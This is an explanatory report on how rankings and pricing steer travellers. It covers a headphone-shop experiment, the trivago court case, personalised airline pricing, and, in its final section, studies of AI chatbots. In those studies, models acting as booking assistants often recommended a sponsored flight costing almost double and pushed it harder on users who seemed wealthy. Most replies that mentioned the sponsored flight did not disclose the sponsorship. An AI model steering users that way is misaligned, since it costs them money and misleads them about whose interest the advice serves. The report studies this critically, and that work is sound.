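The clearest experiment on commercial ranking comes from outside travel. *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024) reports an experiment from February and March 2023 in which 8,009 people used a simulated online shop listing 432 pairs of headphones. The Behavioural Insights Team built the shop with the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

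Each person first stated which kind of headphones they preferred, which features mattered most to them and how much they would pay. The researchers used these answers to score every pair for that person, then randomly assigned people to one of four ranking rules. The consumer-focused rule listed the pairs from highest to lowest score. The commercial rule also took account of preferences and budget, but favoured pairs that cost more than the best match. The income-based rule ignored preferences and chose which price groups to show based on household income. The fourth rule listed the pairs in random order.

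| Ranking rule | Chose the best match | Chose one of the closest 20% of products | Average spending compared with the price of the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-focused | 19.3% | 44% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial | 6.6% | 28% | £7.96 more |
| Random | 2.6% | 7% | £15.60 less |
| Income-based | 1.5% | 5% | £17.17 more |

The commercial rule matched people with suitable headphones much better than random order did. But people under it chose the best match only a third as often as people under the consumer-focused rule, and they overspent by £4.55 more. Human and Jones scale this difference up to about £46 million a year across the UK headphone market, assuming the whole market would behave like the pretend shop.

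Part of the gap in the first column follows from the design. The consumer-focused rule put the best match at the top, so anyone who took the first item got it, though four in five people chose something else. The "best" match was also best only according to answers people gave a few minutes earlier. When the researchers later showed it to those who had missed it, 43% preferred to keep what they had chosen. Excluding these people did not change the results.

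The participants were not spending their own money, which probably made some of them careless. Under the first three rules, they saw a budget and could not go more than 5% over the maximum they had named. The income-based rule had no budget or limit, so some of the £17.17 may be due to the missing limit rather than the order of the products.

The researchers also tested a banner telling people that the shop had ordered the results according to what they had said they wanted. It made no significant difference to how many people chose the best match (20% with the banner, 19% without). However, the researchers showed the banner only with the consumer-focused ranking, where it reassured people about a list that already served them. They did not test whether a warning would help people who see a commercial ranking.

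Three other features appeared only with the commercial ranking. When the shop labelled the products in first, second and fifth place "sponsored", 30% of people chose one of them, compared with 38% without the label. But the people who avoided those products did no better overall, and average overspending hardly changed (£7.71 compared with £7.79). A label showing that the shop recommended a product had no clear effect. People liked the third feature, a button for sorting by price, more than any other, but only 13% used it.

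People could not tell which kind of ranking they were seeing. Under each of the four rules, 73% found the site trustworthy and between 76% and 78% found it transparent. After the researchers explained how the ranking worked, 73% of those who had seen the consumer-focused ranking called it fair, compared with 62% for the commercial one and 57% for the income-based one. The income-based ranking made 28% uncomfortable, compared with 20% for the consumer-focused one.

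The trial is weak evidence on whether less confident shoppers suffer more harm, although Human and Jones conclude that they do. Of the three clusters they sorted participants into, the one that shopped online least and had the lowest confidence in its digital skills chose the best match least often (7%, compared with 9% and 10%). In that cluster, 62% overspent by more than the median, compared with 40% and 44%. But when the researchers divided people by confidence score alone, the more confident half did substantially worse. They did not test either difference for statistical significance. Age may matter more, since people over 55 overspent more than younger people under both the consumer-focused and the commercial rankings, although that comparison was also untested.

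### trivago's green price

Companies rarely let outsiders see how payments affect their rankings, but in an Australian court case, experts for both sides examined trivago's algorithm. trivago, which is part of Expedia Group, compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Under each hotel it showed several offers and highlighted one in large green type. Booking sites chose how much to bid and paid trivago a fee for each click on their offers. trivago's television adverts told Australians that it made it easy to find their ideal hotel "for the best price".

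The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued trivago in 2018 and won. The case was about which offer trivago highlighted for each hotel, not the order of the hotels. Steering is easier to see in the choice of offer, because someone who has already chosen a hotel usually wants the lowest price for it.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia describes data from three dates and four cities. In 66.8% of listings, trivago's algorithm highlighted an offer that was not the cheapest. The difference was usually small, with the highlighted price within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. But when trivago passed over the cheapest offer, the highlighted one came with a higher fee to trivago in 95.9% of cases. trivago also left out offers with fees below a minimum, so some prices never appeared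 on the site.

The two experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov measured how well each factor explained which offers won, and found that the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59% and the price at most 1%. Parkes changed the inputs to see how the winner changed, and found that the price mattered most, at 45.5% to 60%, followed by the fee, at 34% to 45%.

Parkes defended his method with an example from the rental market. If all the flats in an area cost about the same, because nobody visits the overpriced ones, an analysis of which flats people rent might find that natural light matters and rent does not. He argued that, similarly, booking sites needed a low price to have a chance, and the fee then broke ties. The judge did not choose between the two methods, because they applied to different questions. He said the fee was a very significant factor even by Parkes's figures,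 and doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word where the highlighted offer cost much more than the cheapest.

Parkes also argued that the fees might help travellers. In searches he ran in 2019, the highlighted offers tended to be better than the cheapest ones in ways other than price, such as free cancellation or breakfast. He reasoned that a booking site bids more for clicks when it expects more of them to turn into bookings, so a high bid suggests a good offer. This is probably the best argument for letting payments affect a ranking, and it could apply to hotels' commission too. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert knew how the booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether they justified the higher prices.

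Highlighting an offer seems to have been very effective at attracting clicks. Between December 2016 and September 2019, 93% of about 111 million clicks went to the highlighted offer, according to the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Some of those people would have chosen the same offer anyway, as it was often the cheapest or close to it. But about 57 million clicks went to a highlighted offer that was not the cheapest.

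trivago admitted that it received about A$58 million in fees from such clicks, and that customers overpaid booking sites by about A$38 million, according to the ACCC. The judge put the loss at around A$30 million and found that the conduct was intentional, as The New Daily (2022) reported. Spread over the 57 million clicks, that is about 50 cents each, although people who went on to book would have lost more, since many clicks lead to no booking. The court ordered trivago to pay A$44.7 million, which was closer to the A$15 million that trivago had proposed as a maximum than to the A$90 million that the ACCC wanted as a minimum.

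The court punished trivago for misleading people but did not forbid it to take fees into account. It barred trivago for five years from presenting a highlighted offer as the cheapest, or as more attractive than the others, unless that was true.

### What British booking sites promised

In February 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, announced that Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago had agreed to change how they present hotels. The sites promised that by September of that year they would tell people when the commission a hotel pays has affected its place in the results. By the same date they would also stop giving a false impression of how popular a hotel is or how scarce its rooms are, make fairer claims about discounts, and include compulsory charges in the main price.

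The CMA stated that not every site had engaged in every practice, and no court examined the evidence. The settlement therefore shows what worried the regulator, but not how many travellers booked a worse hotel because of commission or how much it cost them. The sites could still rank by commission as long as they disclosed it.

### Hotels that sell more cheaply elsewhere

A booking site can also use its ranking to influence prices. Suppose a hotel charges €120 a night on a booking site and pays 15% commission, so it keeps €102. If it charges €110 on its own website, a guest who books there saves €10 and the hotel keeps €8 more. The booking site gets nothing, even if the guest found the hotel there. If the site responds by moving the hotel down its list, the hotel may lose more from missing bookings than it gains from direct sales, so it might decide to charge €120 everywhere.

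Expedia openly takes prices on other sites into account when ranking hotels. In *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2020) analysed data from booking sites and found that hotels ranked higher on a site when they charged more elsewhere. They consider this consistent with sites punishing hotels that offer lower prices elsewhere.

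There is also a more innocent explanation. People who find a hotel cheaper elsewhere are less likely to book it on the first site, so a model trained on bookings would predict fewer sales for that hotel. It would then slip down the list without anyone at the company intending to punish it. A list that shows Ruth good deals first is useful to her, whatever the company's motive. But the effect on hotels is the same either way, and if it stops them from offering lower prices on their own websites, travellers lose, including those who never use the booking site.

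Rankings can also push prices down. In a preliminary study of data from Expedia's website, Eisfeld found that a hotel ranks higher when it lowers its price on the site. Hotels therefore have a reason to compete on price within Expedia, as well as a reason not to offer lower prices elsewhere.

### The same weight for everyone, or a different one for each traveller

In all these travel cases, the company's interest affects everyone's results in the same way. trivago's algorithm used inputs such as the price, the fee and the hotel's past clicks, but the court's list of inputs includes nothing about the person searching, so Ruth and her neighbour would have seen the same green price.

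A company could instead use personal data to decide how far to steer each customer. It might give commission more weight for people who rarely compare sites, or show more expensive hotels to people with expensive phones. Human and Jones call showing higher-priced products to people who are willing to pay more "price steering", and they tried to test it with their income-based ranking. People who received universal credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, spent £1.42 less than the price of their best match, while everyone else spent £21.45 more. This fits the idea that steering by income raises spending most among people with more to spend. But the ranking also ignored what people wanted and removed their spending limit, so the result doesn't show well what a real shop could achieve. A better test would use the commercial ranking, keep each shopper's spending limit, and add income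 data for a random half of the shoppers.

There is very little public evidence that travel companies steer travellers towards options that pay the company more. Personalised rankings are common. A 2018 European Commission study, cited by Human and Jones, found them on 61% of 160 online shopping sites. But these rankings may be designed to please the customer. A helpful system and an exploitative one would both show expensive hotels to someone who has always booked them. Comparing two customers' screens can therefore show that their lists differ, but not why.

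To find out whether rankings favour hotels that pay the company more, a researcher would need its records of what each hotel pays. Korganbekova and Zuber had access to internal records at Wayfair, and Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov inferred another retailer's aims from its rankings. Neither team found that personalisation left shoppers worse off, but neither company sells travel. Booking.com and Expedia do not publish how much weight they give to commission, so outsiders cannot tell whether that weight is the same for every customer.

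Giving commission the same weight for everyone can still steer some people more than others. In the invented scoring rule, Porto hotel A pays €15 in commission and hotel B pays €28. Suppose commission has a weight of 0.2. Ruth has a 0.10 chance of booking A and a 0.08 chance of booking B, so the site lists A first. If the site predicts that Tom has a 0.10 chance of booking A and a 0.095 chance of booking B, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.96, so he sees B first, even though he is slightly more likely to book A.

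If Tom does like both hotels about equally, this hardly matters to him. But the site may also make nearly equal predictions for a traveller because it knows little about her. She may strongly prefer A in a way that three work trips did not reveal, and the commission would then determine which hotel she sees first.

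## Do travellers pay different prices because of who they are?

Steering changes which hotels Ruth notices, but she can still open any of them and see what it costs. Prices can also differ between travellers, and the reasons are much harder to find out. If a flight to Porto costs Ruth €180 on Monday and €230 on Wednesday, the airline may have raised the fare because of something it learned about her, or because forty other people bought seats on Tuesday.

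### Three ways to charge people different amounts

Dynamic pricing explains a lot of the movement in air fares. According to Thrifty Traveler, a site about cheap flights, an airline sorts each search into one of more than 20 price levels, or fare buckets, and adjusts the fares through the day. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* that analysts used to rely on rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20% once a flight was a quarter full. AI models now use dozens of variables in real time. This mostly means fewer bargains on busy routes, though it can mean lower fares on quiet ones.

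Dynamic pricing can be harsh without using any data about the buyer, because a surge in searches for the same seats can be enough to raise fares. As Hurricane Milton approached the US East Coast in October 2024, travellers posted fares that had jumped from $83 to $850 and from $140 to $1,200, according to the National Consumers League (2026).

The second way is a discount or benefit that only some customers get, such as Booking.com's Genius rates or offers emailed to people who a model predicts will respond. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who gets cheap flights and hotel upgrades?* reports that Delta Air Lines discounts fares for frequent-flyer members who have to travel because a close relative has died, and that Marriott uses AI to decide which loyalty members get a better room for the same price.

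Under personalised pricing, the third way, the price itself depends on data about the buyer. This can produce the same price difference as a discount. Ruth pays €30 more than Tom whether an airline lists a seat at €150 and sends him €30 off, or lists it at €120 and adds €30 for her. But in the first case the public price limits what Ruth can pay, and she may know that discounts exist and look for one.

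Whether a company uses AI to set prices is a separate question from whether it charges people different prices. An AI model can set one fare for everybody, and a company could charge iPhone owners 5% more with a simple rule. American, Southwest, Alaska and United all said in 2025 that they do not use AI to set fares, but we can't conclude from this whether their fares depend on the buyer.

### Why an airline would like to know who is buying

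Suppose a flight has plenty of empty seats and an extra passenger costs the airline nothing. Ten leisure travellers would each pay up to €120 for a seat, and three business travellers would each pay up to €300. If the airline has to charge everyone the same price, it charges €120, because selling 13 seats at €120 brings in €1,560, while selling three at €300 brings in €900.

Now suppose that eight business travellers want to fly. At €120 the airline sells 18 seats and takes €2,160, while at €300 it sells eight and takes €2,400. It charges €300, and the ten leisure travellers stay at home. The higher price brings in more once there are at least seven business travellers. The table shows what changes if the airline can tell the groups apart and charge each the most it will pay.

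| Business travellers | Pricing | Fare | Passengers | Airline's revenue | Travellers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One price | €120 | 13 | €1,560 | €540 |
| 3 | Separate prices | €120 or €300 | 13 | €2,100 | €0 |
| 8 | One price | €300 | 8 | €2,400 | €0 |
| 8 | Separate prices | €120 or €300 | 18 | €3,600 | €0 |

With three business travellers, separate prices only transfer money to the airline. Each business traveller pays €180 more than before, the airline gains €540, and the leisure travellers are unaffected. With eight business travellers, nobody pays more than before, ten more people fly, and the airline takes in €1,200 more.

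The leisure travellers in the last row gain nothing financially, because they pay exactly what the trip is worth to them. A real airline would not know that value so precisely. If it charged them €100 to be safe, each would be €20 better off, and the airline would still take in €3,400.

Airlines have long separated business travellers from leisure travellers without personal data, by attaching conditions to cheap seats. People who book early can get the low fare, while those who book the day before pay the high one. This sometimes misclassifies people, such as someone who has to book late because a parent has fallen ill abroad and so pays the fare meant for business travellers. An airline that knew more about that person could charge them less, or it could take advantage of their need to travel.

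### What would prove it

Two screenshots with different prices are weak evidence that travellers are charged according to who they are. The last cheap seat may have sold between one search and the next, or a comparison site may have shown an old price. One traveller may also have searched for four seats when only three were left at the lowest fare, in which case many booking systems quote the higher fare for all four. In April 2026, a post on X about a $230 jump in a JetBlue fare set off accusations of surveillance pricing, although ordinary dynamic pricing can produce a jump of that size.

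A convincing test would send the same search to the same site at the same moment from many accounts. Some accounts should be identical, to show how much prices vary for reasons unrelated to the traveller. The others should differ in one trait, such as a frequent-flyer login, the type of phone, or a week of searching for funerals. If, over hundreds of searches, prices differ more between accounts that differ in that trait than between identical accounts, the trait is affecting the price. The company's records of its pricing model's inputs would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

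### What people found when they looked

In the best-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the American booking site Orbitz had begun to show Mac users different and sometimes more expensive hotels than Windows users. Orbitz had found that Mac users spent as much as 30% more a night on hotels, so it was using a crude piece of personal data to steer customers. It said it did not charge Mac users more for the same room, and anyone could still sort the list by price.

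*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) used the accounts and cookies of more than 300 real people to test 16 shopping sites, some of them travel sites, and found some form of personalisation on nine. Orbitz and CheapTickets gave lower prices on some hotels to people who had logged in as members, and Travelocity did the same for people searching on Apple phones and tablets. Expedia and Hotels.com showed some users more expensive hotels than others, apparently because the sites had put them in different groups of an A/B test.

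On the travel sites, the price differences looked like discounts, and at least some of the steering did not depend on who the user was. Ivanova (2025) notes in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* that travel sites a decade earlier showed different prices for the same itinerary depending on details such as the browser.

Air fares were harder to study because some airlines' prices changed so much that cause and effect were hard to establish. For *Crying Wolf?* (2014), Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues spent three weeks testing whether airlines charged different simulated customers different prices, and found no evidence that any did so systematically. These audits are more than ten years old, so they are poor evidence of what sites do now, but their methods would still work.

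### A price for "you, the individual"

Delta's work with Fetcherr, an Israeli start-up that sells pricing software to airlines including Virgin Atlantic and WestJet, revived the argument over personalised pricing. At Delta's investor day in November 2024, its then president, Glen Hauenstein, said that the airline would eventually have a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". He compared the software to a "super analyst" working around the clock, and expected the rollout to take several years.

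Fetcherr had made similar promises. Its chief executive, Roy Cohen, said in 2024 that the company had trained its system on "all the data we can get our hands on". A post on its website, with a section on "Hyper-Personalization at Scale", listed a customer's lifetime value and past purchases among the factors that could shape an offer.

On 10 July 2025, Hauenstein told analysts that AI was involved in about 3% of Delta's domestic fares and that Delta planned to raise this to 20% in the near term, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*. Ivanova reported that Delta meant to reach 20% by the end of the year, and that the 3% share was triple what it had been nine months earlier.

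Three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner, wrote to Delta on 21 July, warning that fares would rise to each customer's personal "pain point" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). They asked what data the system used, how many passengers a day saw its fares, and whether the 20% referred to advertised fares, purchased fares or routes.

The next day, Fetcherr's post reappeared on its website. Thrifty Traveler compared the two versions and found four changes. Fetcherr had updated the date, corrected a spelling mistake, added a missing bracket and removed the whole section on personalised fares.

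In Delta's published answer, dated 31 July, senior executive Peter Carter wrote that the airline had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data (Delta, 2025). He described Fetcherr's system as a pilot that uses aggregated data to recommend higher or lower prices to human analysts, who oversee and adjust them. He also wrote that the airline shares no personal information with Fetcherr and that customers can see Delta's fares without signing in.

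Senator Ruben Gallego replied that Delta's denial that it personalises ticket prices with AI was welcome if true, but that the company was telling investors one thing and the public another, according to his office. The travel writer Gary Leff argued in *Delta Just Told Congress They Aren't Personalizing Ticket Prices With AI* that the company was neither lying to Congress nor committing securities fraud, only choosing its words very carefully. He thinks AI is more likely to give airlines the confidence to offer particular customers lower prices, because anyone who gets a worse price can buy without logging in.

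In August 2026, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on a podcast that the airline used only a small fraction of its data in areas such as pricing. In *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026), Leff interpreted Delta's plans as pointing towards different fares for individual passengers. Also in August, Democrats on the House of Representatives' Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) put questions to eight airlines and cited a study in which an airline raised its revenue by up to 6% through AI pricing based on consumer information. That would be important evidence, but the claim is second-hand and "consumer information" could mean many things.

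On 28 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces US consumer law, opened a study of personalised pricing. It ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law (James, 2026), and Delta repeated its denial (Wenk, 2026). The FTC had already published a study on the subject in January 2025, but it now says that study examined only consultancies and "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions.

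On 1 December, eight passengers filed a proposed class action in Georgia against Delta, Fetcherr and Sabre, a travel technology company. They allege that Delta builds profiles of people from their visits to its website and app, public records, and data from financial institutions and credit agencies, and feeds these into the other two companies' AI systems to decide which fares people see. This would break Delta's contractual promises to offer direct customers the lowest applicable published fare and to follow its privacy policy, according to TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026). Delta denies the claims, according to WSB-TV's *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI* (2026).

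### What outsiders can't check

Hauenstein's and Carter's statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. Hauenstein may have described an ambition that Delta has since dropped. He may also have meant a price for a very specific request, such as a refundable ticket in a particular cabin on particular dates. Anyone who made that request would get the same price. Or Delta may define "personal data" narrowly.

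Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) explores the last possibility. Companies often use "personal data" to mean names, email addresses and phone numbers, but not device details or browsing patterns. Even a model without personal data could produce personal prices. If people who search from a certain browser, area or type of phone tend to accept higher fares, a model could learn that from aggregated records and charge more to anyone who fits the pattern. So the software may learn from aggregated data, as Carter says, and still use details about Ruth when she searches.

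Elsewhere in his letter, he wrote that ticket pricing "never takes into account personal data", and that fares depend on objective criteria "such as" route, advance purchase, length of stay and refundability. Two people making the same request at the same moment would see the same fare if that list were complete, but "such as" means it may not be.

Carter also pointed out that Delta files its fares publicly several times a day through ATPCO, the industry's fare clearing house. These filings show which fares exist, but an airline could in principle still choose which of them to show a particular customer. It is also unclear whether airlines have the technology to do this widely. Thrifty Traveler wrote in July 2025 that the industry wanted personalised fares but that its old systems could not yet deliver them, while Georgetown Law's contributors wrote in September that airlines had recently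 gained the ability. Under a newer industry standard, a search on a site other than the airline's own can include the traveller's frequent-flyer number, which the airline can use to tailor the flights and prices it sends back. The Georgetown contributors do not show that any airline raises fares this way.

Delta was probably not using identifiable personal data to set fares in 2025. Its denial is specific and addressed to senators, and the company would face serious consequences if it were false. It is much less clear what Delta's software uses now, or whether the company reached its 20% target.

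### What happened to customers in experiments

Researchers have studied tests of tailored prices and offers at companies in other industries. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) worked with an online recruitment company, whose customers are employers. The company charged randomly chosen customers different prices. The researchers used the results to train a model that estimates how each type of customer responds to price. They then used the model to set personalised prices and checked its predictions in a second live experiment.

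The company turned out to have been charging far too little for its own good. The table sets profit and consumer surplus under its old price at 100. (The published percentages imply the 69.)

| | Old price for everyone | Best single price | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100 | 155 | 186 |
| Consumer surplus | 100 | about 69 | 53 |

Personalised prices cut total consumer surplus by 23% compared with the most profitable single price. But the company had already cut it by about 31% when it found out how much more it could charge everybody and raised its price to that level. A ban on personalised pricing would not have prevented that larger loss.

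More than 60% of customers paid less under personalised prices than under the best single price. Customers as a group can still be worse off if the others lose more than these customers save. If six customers out of ten save €10 each and the other four pay €30 more each, the group is €60 worse off. Whether that is a good result depends partly on who the six are. Dubé and Misra found that overall welfare can rise if the calculation gives extra weight to people who have less.

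Dubé and Misra also simulated giving the company more or less detailed data, and found that customers' surplus did not fall steadily as the detail increased. The example with eight business travellers shows one way this can happen, because an airline with no data prices the leisure travellers out. They conclude that some limits on data may not help consumers.

A newer study, *Coarse Personalization* (Zhang and Misra, 2026), looks at discounts, where nobody pays more than the list price. It uses an experiment in which a food delivery platform sent various money-off and percentage-off promotions to 1.2 million customers. The platform has to decide how many kinds of promotion to run, because each extra one takes work to set up and monitor, which the researchers put at $1,000. For each number of promotions from one to ten, they estimated which customers would get which promotion and who would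 gain.

The company's profit was highest with five promotions. Total surplus, which adds the customers' gains to the company's, was highest with three, and customers did best with a single promotion for everybody. Going from one promotion to three raised the company's profit by $22,768 and cost customers $13,032. With four or more, customers lost more than the company gained.

That is shaky evidence that a company left to itself will personalise more than is good for everyone taken together. The plan with the highest estimated profit tends to be one whose estimate is too high by luck. After Zhang and Misra correct for this, profit and total surplus both peak at three promotions. The conflict between the company and its customers remains, but it is tiny, since $13,032 spread over 1.2 million customers is about a cent each.

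In both studies, the company gained far more from finding a better price or discount for everybody than from personalising it. The platform's old 10% discount brought in an estimated $332,000 in extra profit, and the best single discount, about $1.69, would have brought in $810,000. Full personalisation would have raised that only to $841,000. Airlines have been adjusting fares for decades, so they may have less to gain from a better single price than these two companies did.

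### Is it unfair?

The main objection to personalised pricing is that it charges people more when they badly need something. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, gave the example of an airline that charges someone more because it knows they need to fly across the country after a death in the family. Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban, imagines an airline that knows a customer has searched for a family obituary. Nobody has shown that an airline raises fares in this way. The example clarifies the objection because Delta could use the same information to give that customer the bereavement discount it already offers.

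Dynamic pricing also charges people more when they need to travel, as the hurricane fares did, so that can't be the only objection to personal prices. A high fare before a storm at least applies to anyone who wants the seat, and travellers can compare notes about it. With a personal price, Ruth would not know that Tom was paying less, and she would have no public price to complain about. An airline that knew she had no alternative could also raise her fare on a half-empty plane, when it couldn't justify the increase by a shortage of seats.

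Economists reply that separate prices often bring in people whom a single price would exclude. The example with eight business travellers is the simplest case, and the recruitment company's customers also fit this pattern, since most of them paid less. Under a single price, customers who would pay little either stay away or get a low price that the company can't keep up for long if it loses money.

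In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Z. John Zhang, who studies pricing at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that all airlines will adopt personalised pricing and be worse off, because they will compete harder for customers and fares will fall. Suppose an airline knows that Tom usually flies with its rival. It can offer him €100 instead of its normal €150 without cutting the fare for its own regulars. The rival can do the same for the first airline's regulars, and soon both have to discount to keep their customers.

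The first reply assumes that people who would pay less for a ticket also have less money. That is often true of leisure and business travellers, but what people will pay also depends on how much choice they have. Ruth can travel only when her children's school is closed, so she may accept a higher fare than a richer couple who can go any week. Ivanova cites a finding by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, that the wealthiest customers got the best deals and the poorest the worst, because the poorest are least likely to have other options. The group opposes surveillance pricing, so its finding needs independent confirmation. Matching airlines' fare records to passengers' incomes could show which pattern holds in travel.

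Zhang's argument fails on a route with only one airline, so Ruth, flying from Cork, may have to take whatever fare the only direct airline offers. The argument also assumes that knowing more about customers makes companies compete for them. In Kaye's simulation of Expedia, better matches instead let hotels raise their prices. Airlines are less able to do this because seats on the same route are more alike than hotels are, so Zhang may well be right about a route like London to New York.

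## What changes when an AI assistant gives the recommendation?

Ruth can judge whether a hotel or a fare is good value only by comparing it with others. A results page lets her do that, even if the site has put the hotels that pay it more at the top. An AI assistant usually gives her a few sentences instead. If she asks one for somewhere to stay in Porto, it might suggest a flat by the river, mention one alternative and offer to book.

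An AI assistant will be an improvement for many travellers. Ruth can tell it that her son wakes at five and her husband can't manage stairs, which no search form asks about. But an assistant has more ways to steer her than a list does. A high place in Expedia's list got a hotel more clicks but didn't make people who had already opened its page more likely to book. An assistant picks the hotels Ruth hears about and writes the descriptions she reads while she decides. She can ask for more options, but she can't scroll down to the fortieth hotel herself.

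Advertising labels suit lists better than conversation. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that a traveller looking at ten options can give less weight to the one labelled as sponsored, but there is no place for the label when a model reduces the ten to one sentence. The assistant could still say that a hotel pays for its place, but in experiments it often doesn't.

### How a sponsor gets into the advice

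Many assistants run on a large language model that another company built. Before the traveller's first message, the travel company's software gives the model a text called the system prompt, which the traveller doesn't see. The prompt might contain a list of available flights and instructions to act as a booking assistant and favour certain partner airlines. The model then bases its reply on both the prompt and the traveller's question.

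An instruction to a model to favour partners has no fixed strength, unlike the weight w in the invented ranking rule for Porto hotels. Its effect depends on the model, and the company won't know how large it is without testing.

A company can also influence the advice by choosing which options the model receives. If the software passes on only partner hotels, even a model that always tries to help the traveller can recommend nothing else. Paid items can also come from outside services that an assistant consults. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) checked 101,363 public servers that offer tools to AI agents and found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of them. Where there were ads, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and the user sees that label only if the model includes it in its answer.

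### Twenty-three models and two flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how AI models respond when a booking site encourages them to favour its sponsors. Each model acted as the assistant for a site that earns extra commission from a few airlines. In the system prompt, the researchers suggested that it prioritise those airlines but did not require it to. A user then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsor's flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting. They picked the sponsors at random each time, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

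Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newest models, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Larger models were not reliably better for the traveller. Larger versions of Claude and Gemini recommended the sponsor less often than smaller ones, and larger GPT models did so slightly less often, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models were worse than their smaller versions.

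Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though usually still more often than the instruction implied. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

A traveller who asks which flight to take and gets the one that costs almost double is no better off because the model was following its operator's instructions. Those instructions are a good reason to blame the travel company more than the model, and the researchers want websites, as well as the firms that build models, to answer for what their chatbots do.

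### Dearer advice for people who seem well off

On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose requests contained details, such as their job, that suggested a comfortable income. They recommended it to 64.1% of these users and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users who seemed well off, but the paper gives its rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for users who seemed well off rose by 17.5 points.

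To separate the traveller's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the site's commission rate outright, then fitted this formula to the recommendations:

chance of recommending the sponsor = S(a + b × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + c × commission rate × sponsored fare)

S is the same curve that Airbnb's ranking model uses to turn a difference between scores into a probability. a measures the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, b how much the traveller's extra cost matters, and c how much the company's commission matters. The extra cost is divided by the traveller's wealth, so the same amount counts for less when the traveller is rich. An extra $700 is 70% of a traveller's wealth if they have $1,000, but 0.35% if they have $200,000.

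For most models, a was moderate to high, b was positive and c was inconsistent. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight in a rerun of this test, with 100 trials for each figure.

| Site's commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
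| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed anything, while a richer user almost always got the dearer flight.

It can be reasonable to consider a traveller's wealth, since a rich person may gladly pay more for a better flight. Here, though, the more expensive flight was no better, and the two options differed mainly in price and in who paid the site. Orbitz chose to show Mac users different and sometimes more expensive hotels, whereas a company that uses one of these models could steer some customers harder than others without intending to.

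Models may also spend travellers' money freely when there is no sponsor. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and a few extras. The study used these choices to work out how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view, and compared the amounts with those from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The three models that gave usable results (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro) would generally pay more than the guests. The amounts rose when the prompt described an employer-paid business trip or included expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student on a budget. An assistant that could see Ruth's three work trips might therefore choose too expensive a room for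 her family holiday.

### What the replies left out

In a further test, Wu and colleagues had the user name the airline they wanted to book, which was never a sponsor. All the models at least sometimes mentioned the sponsor's more expensive flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about price, flight time or stops. But when models mentioned the sponsor, on average 65% of the replies didn't make clear that it was a sponsor, and 21% left out the price, mostly replies from older or weaker models.

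The table shows this alongside the first test. The second column averages the rates that Wu and colleagues report for each kind of user and reasoning setting.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when mentioning the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

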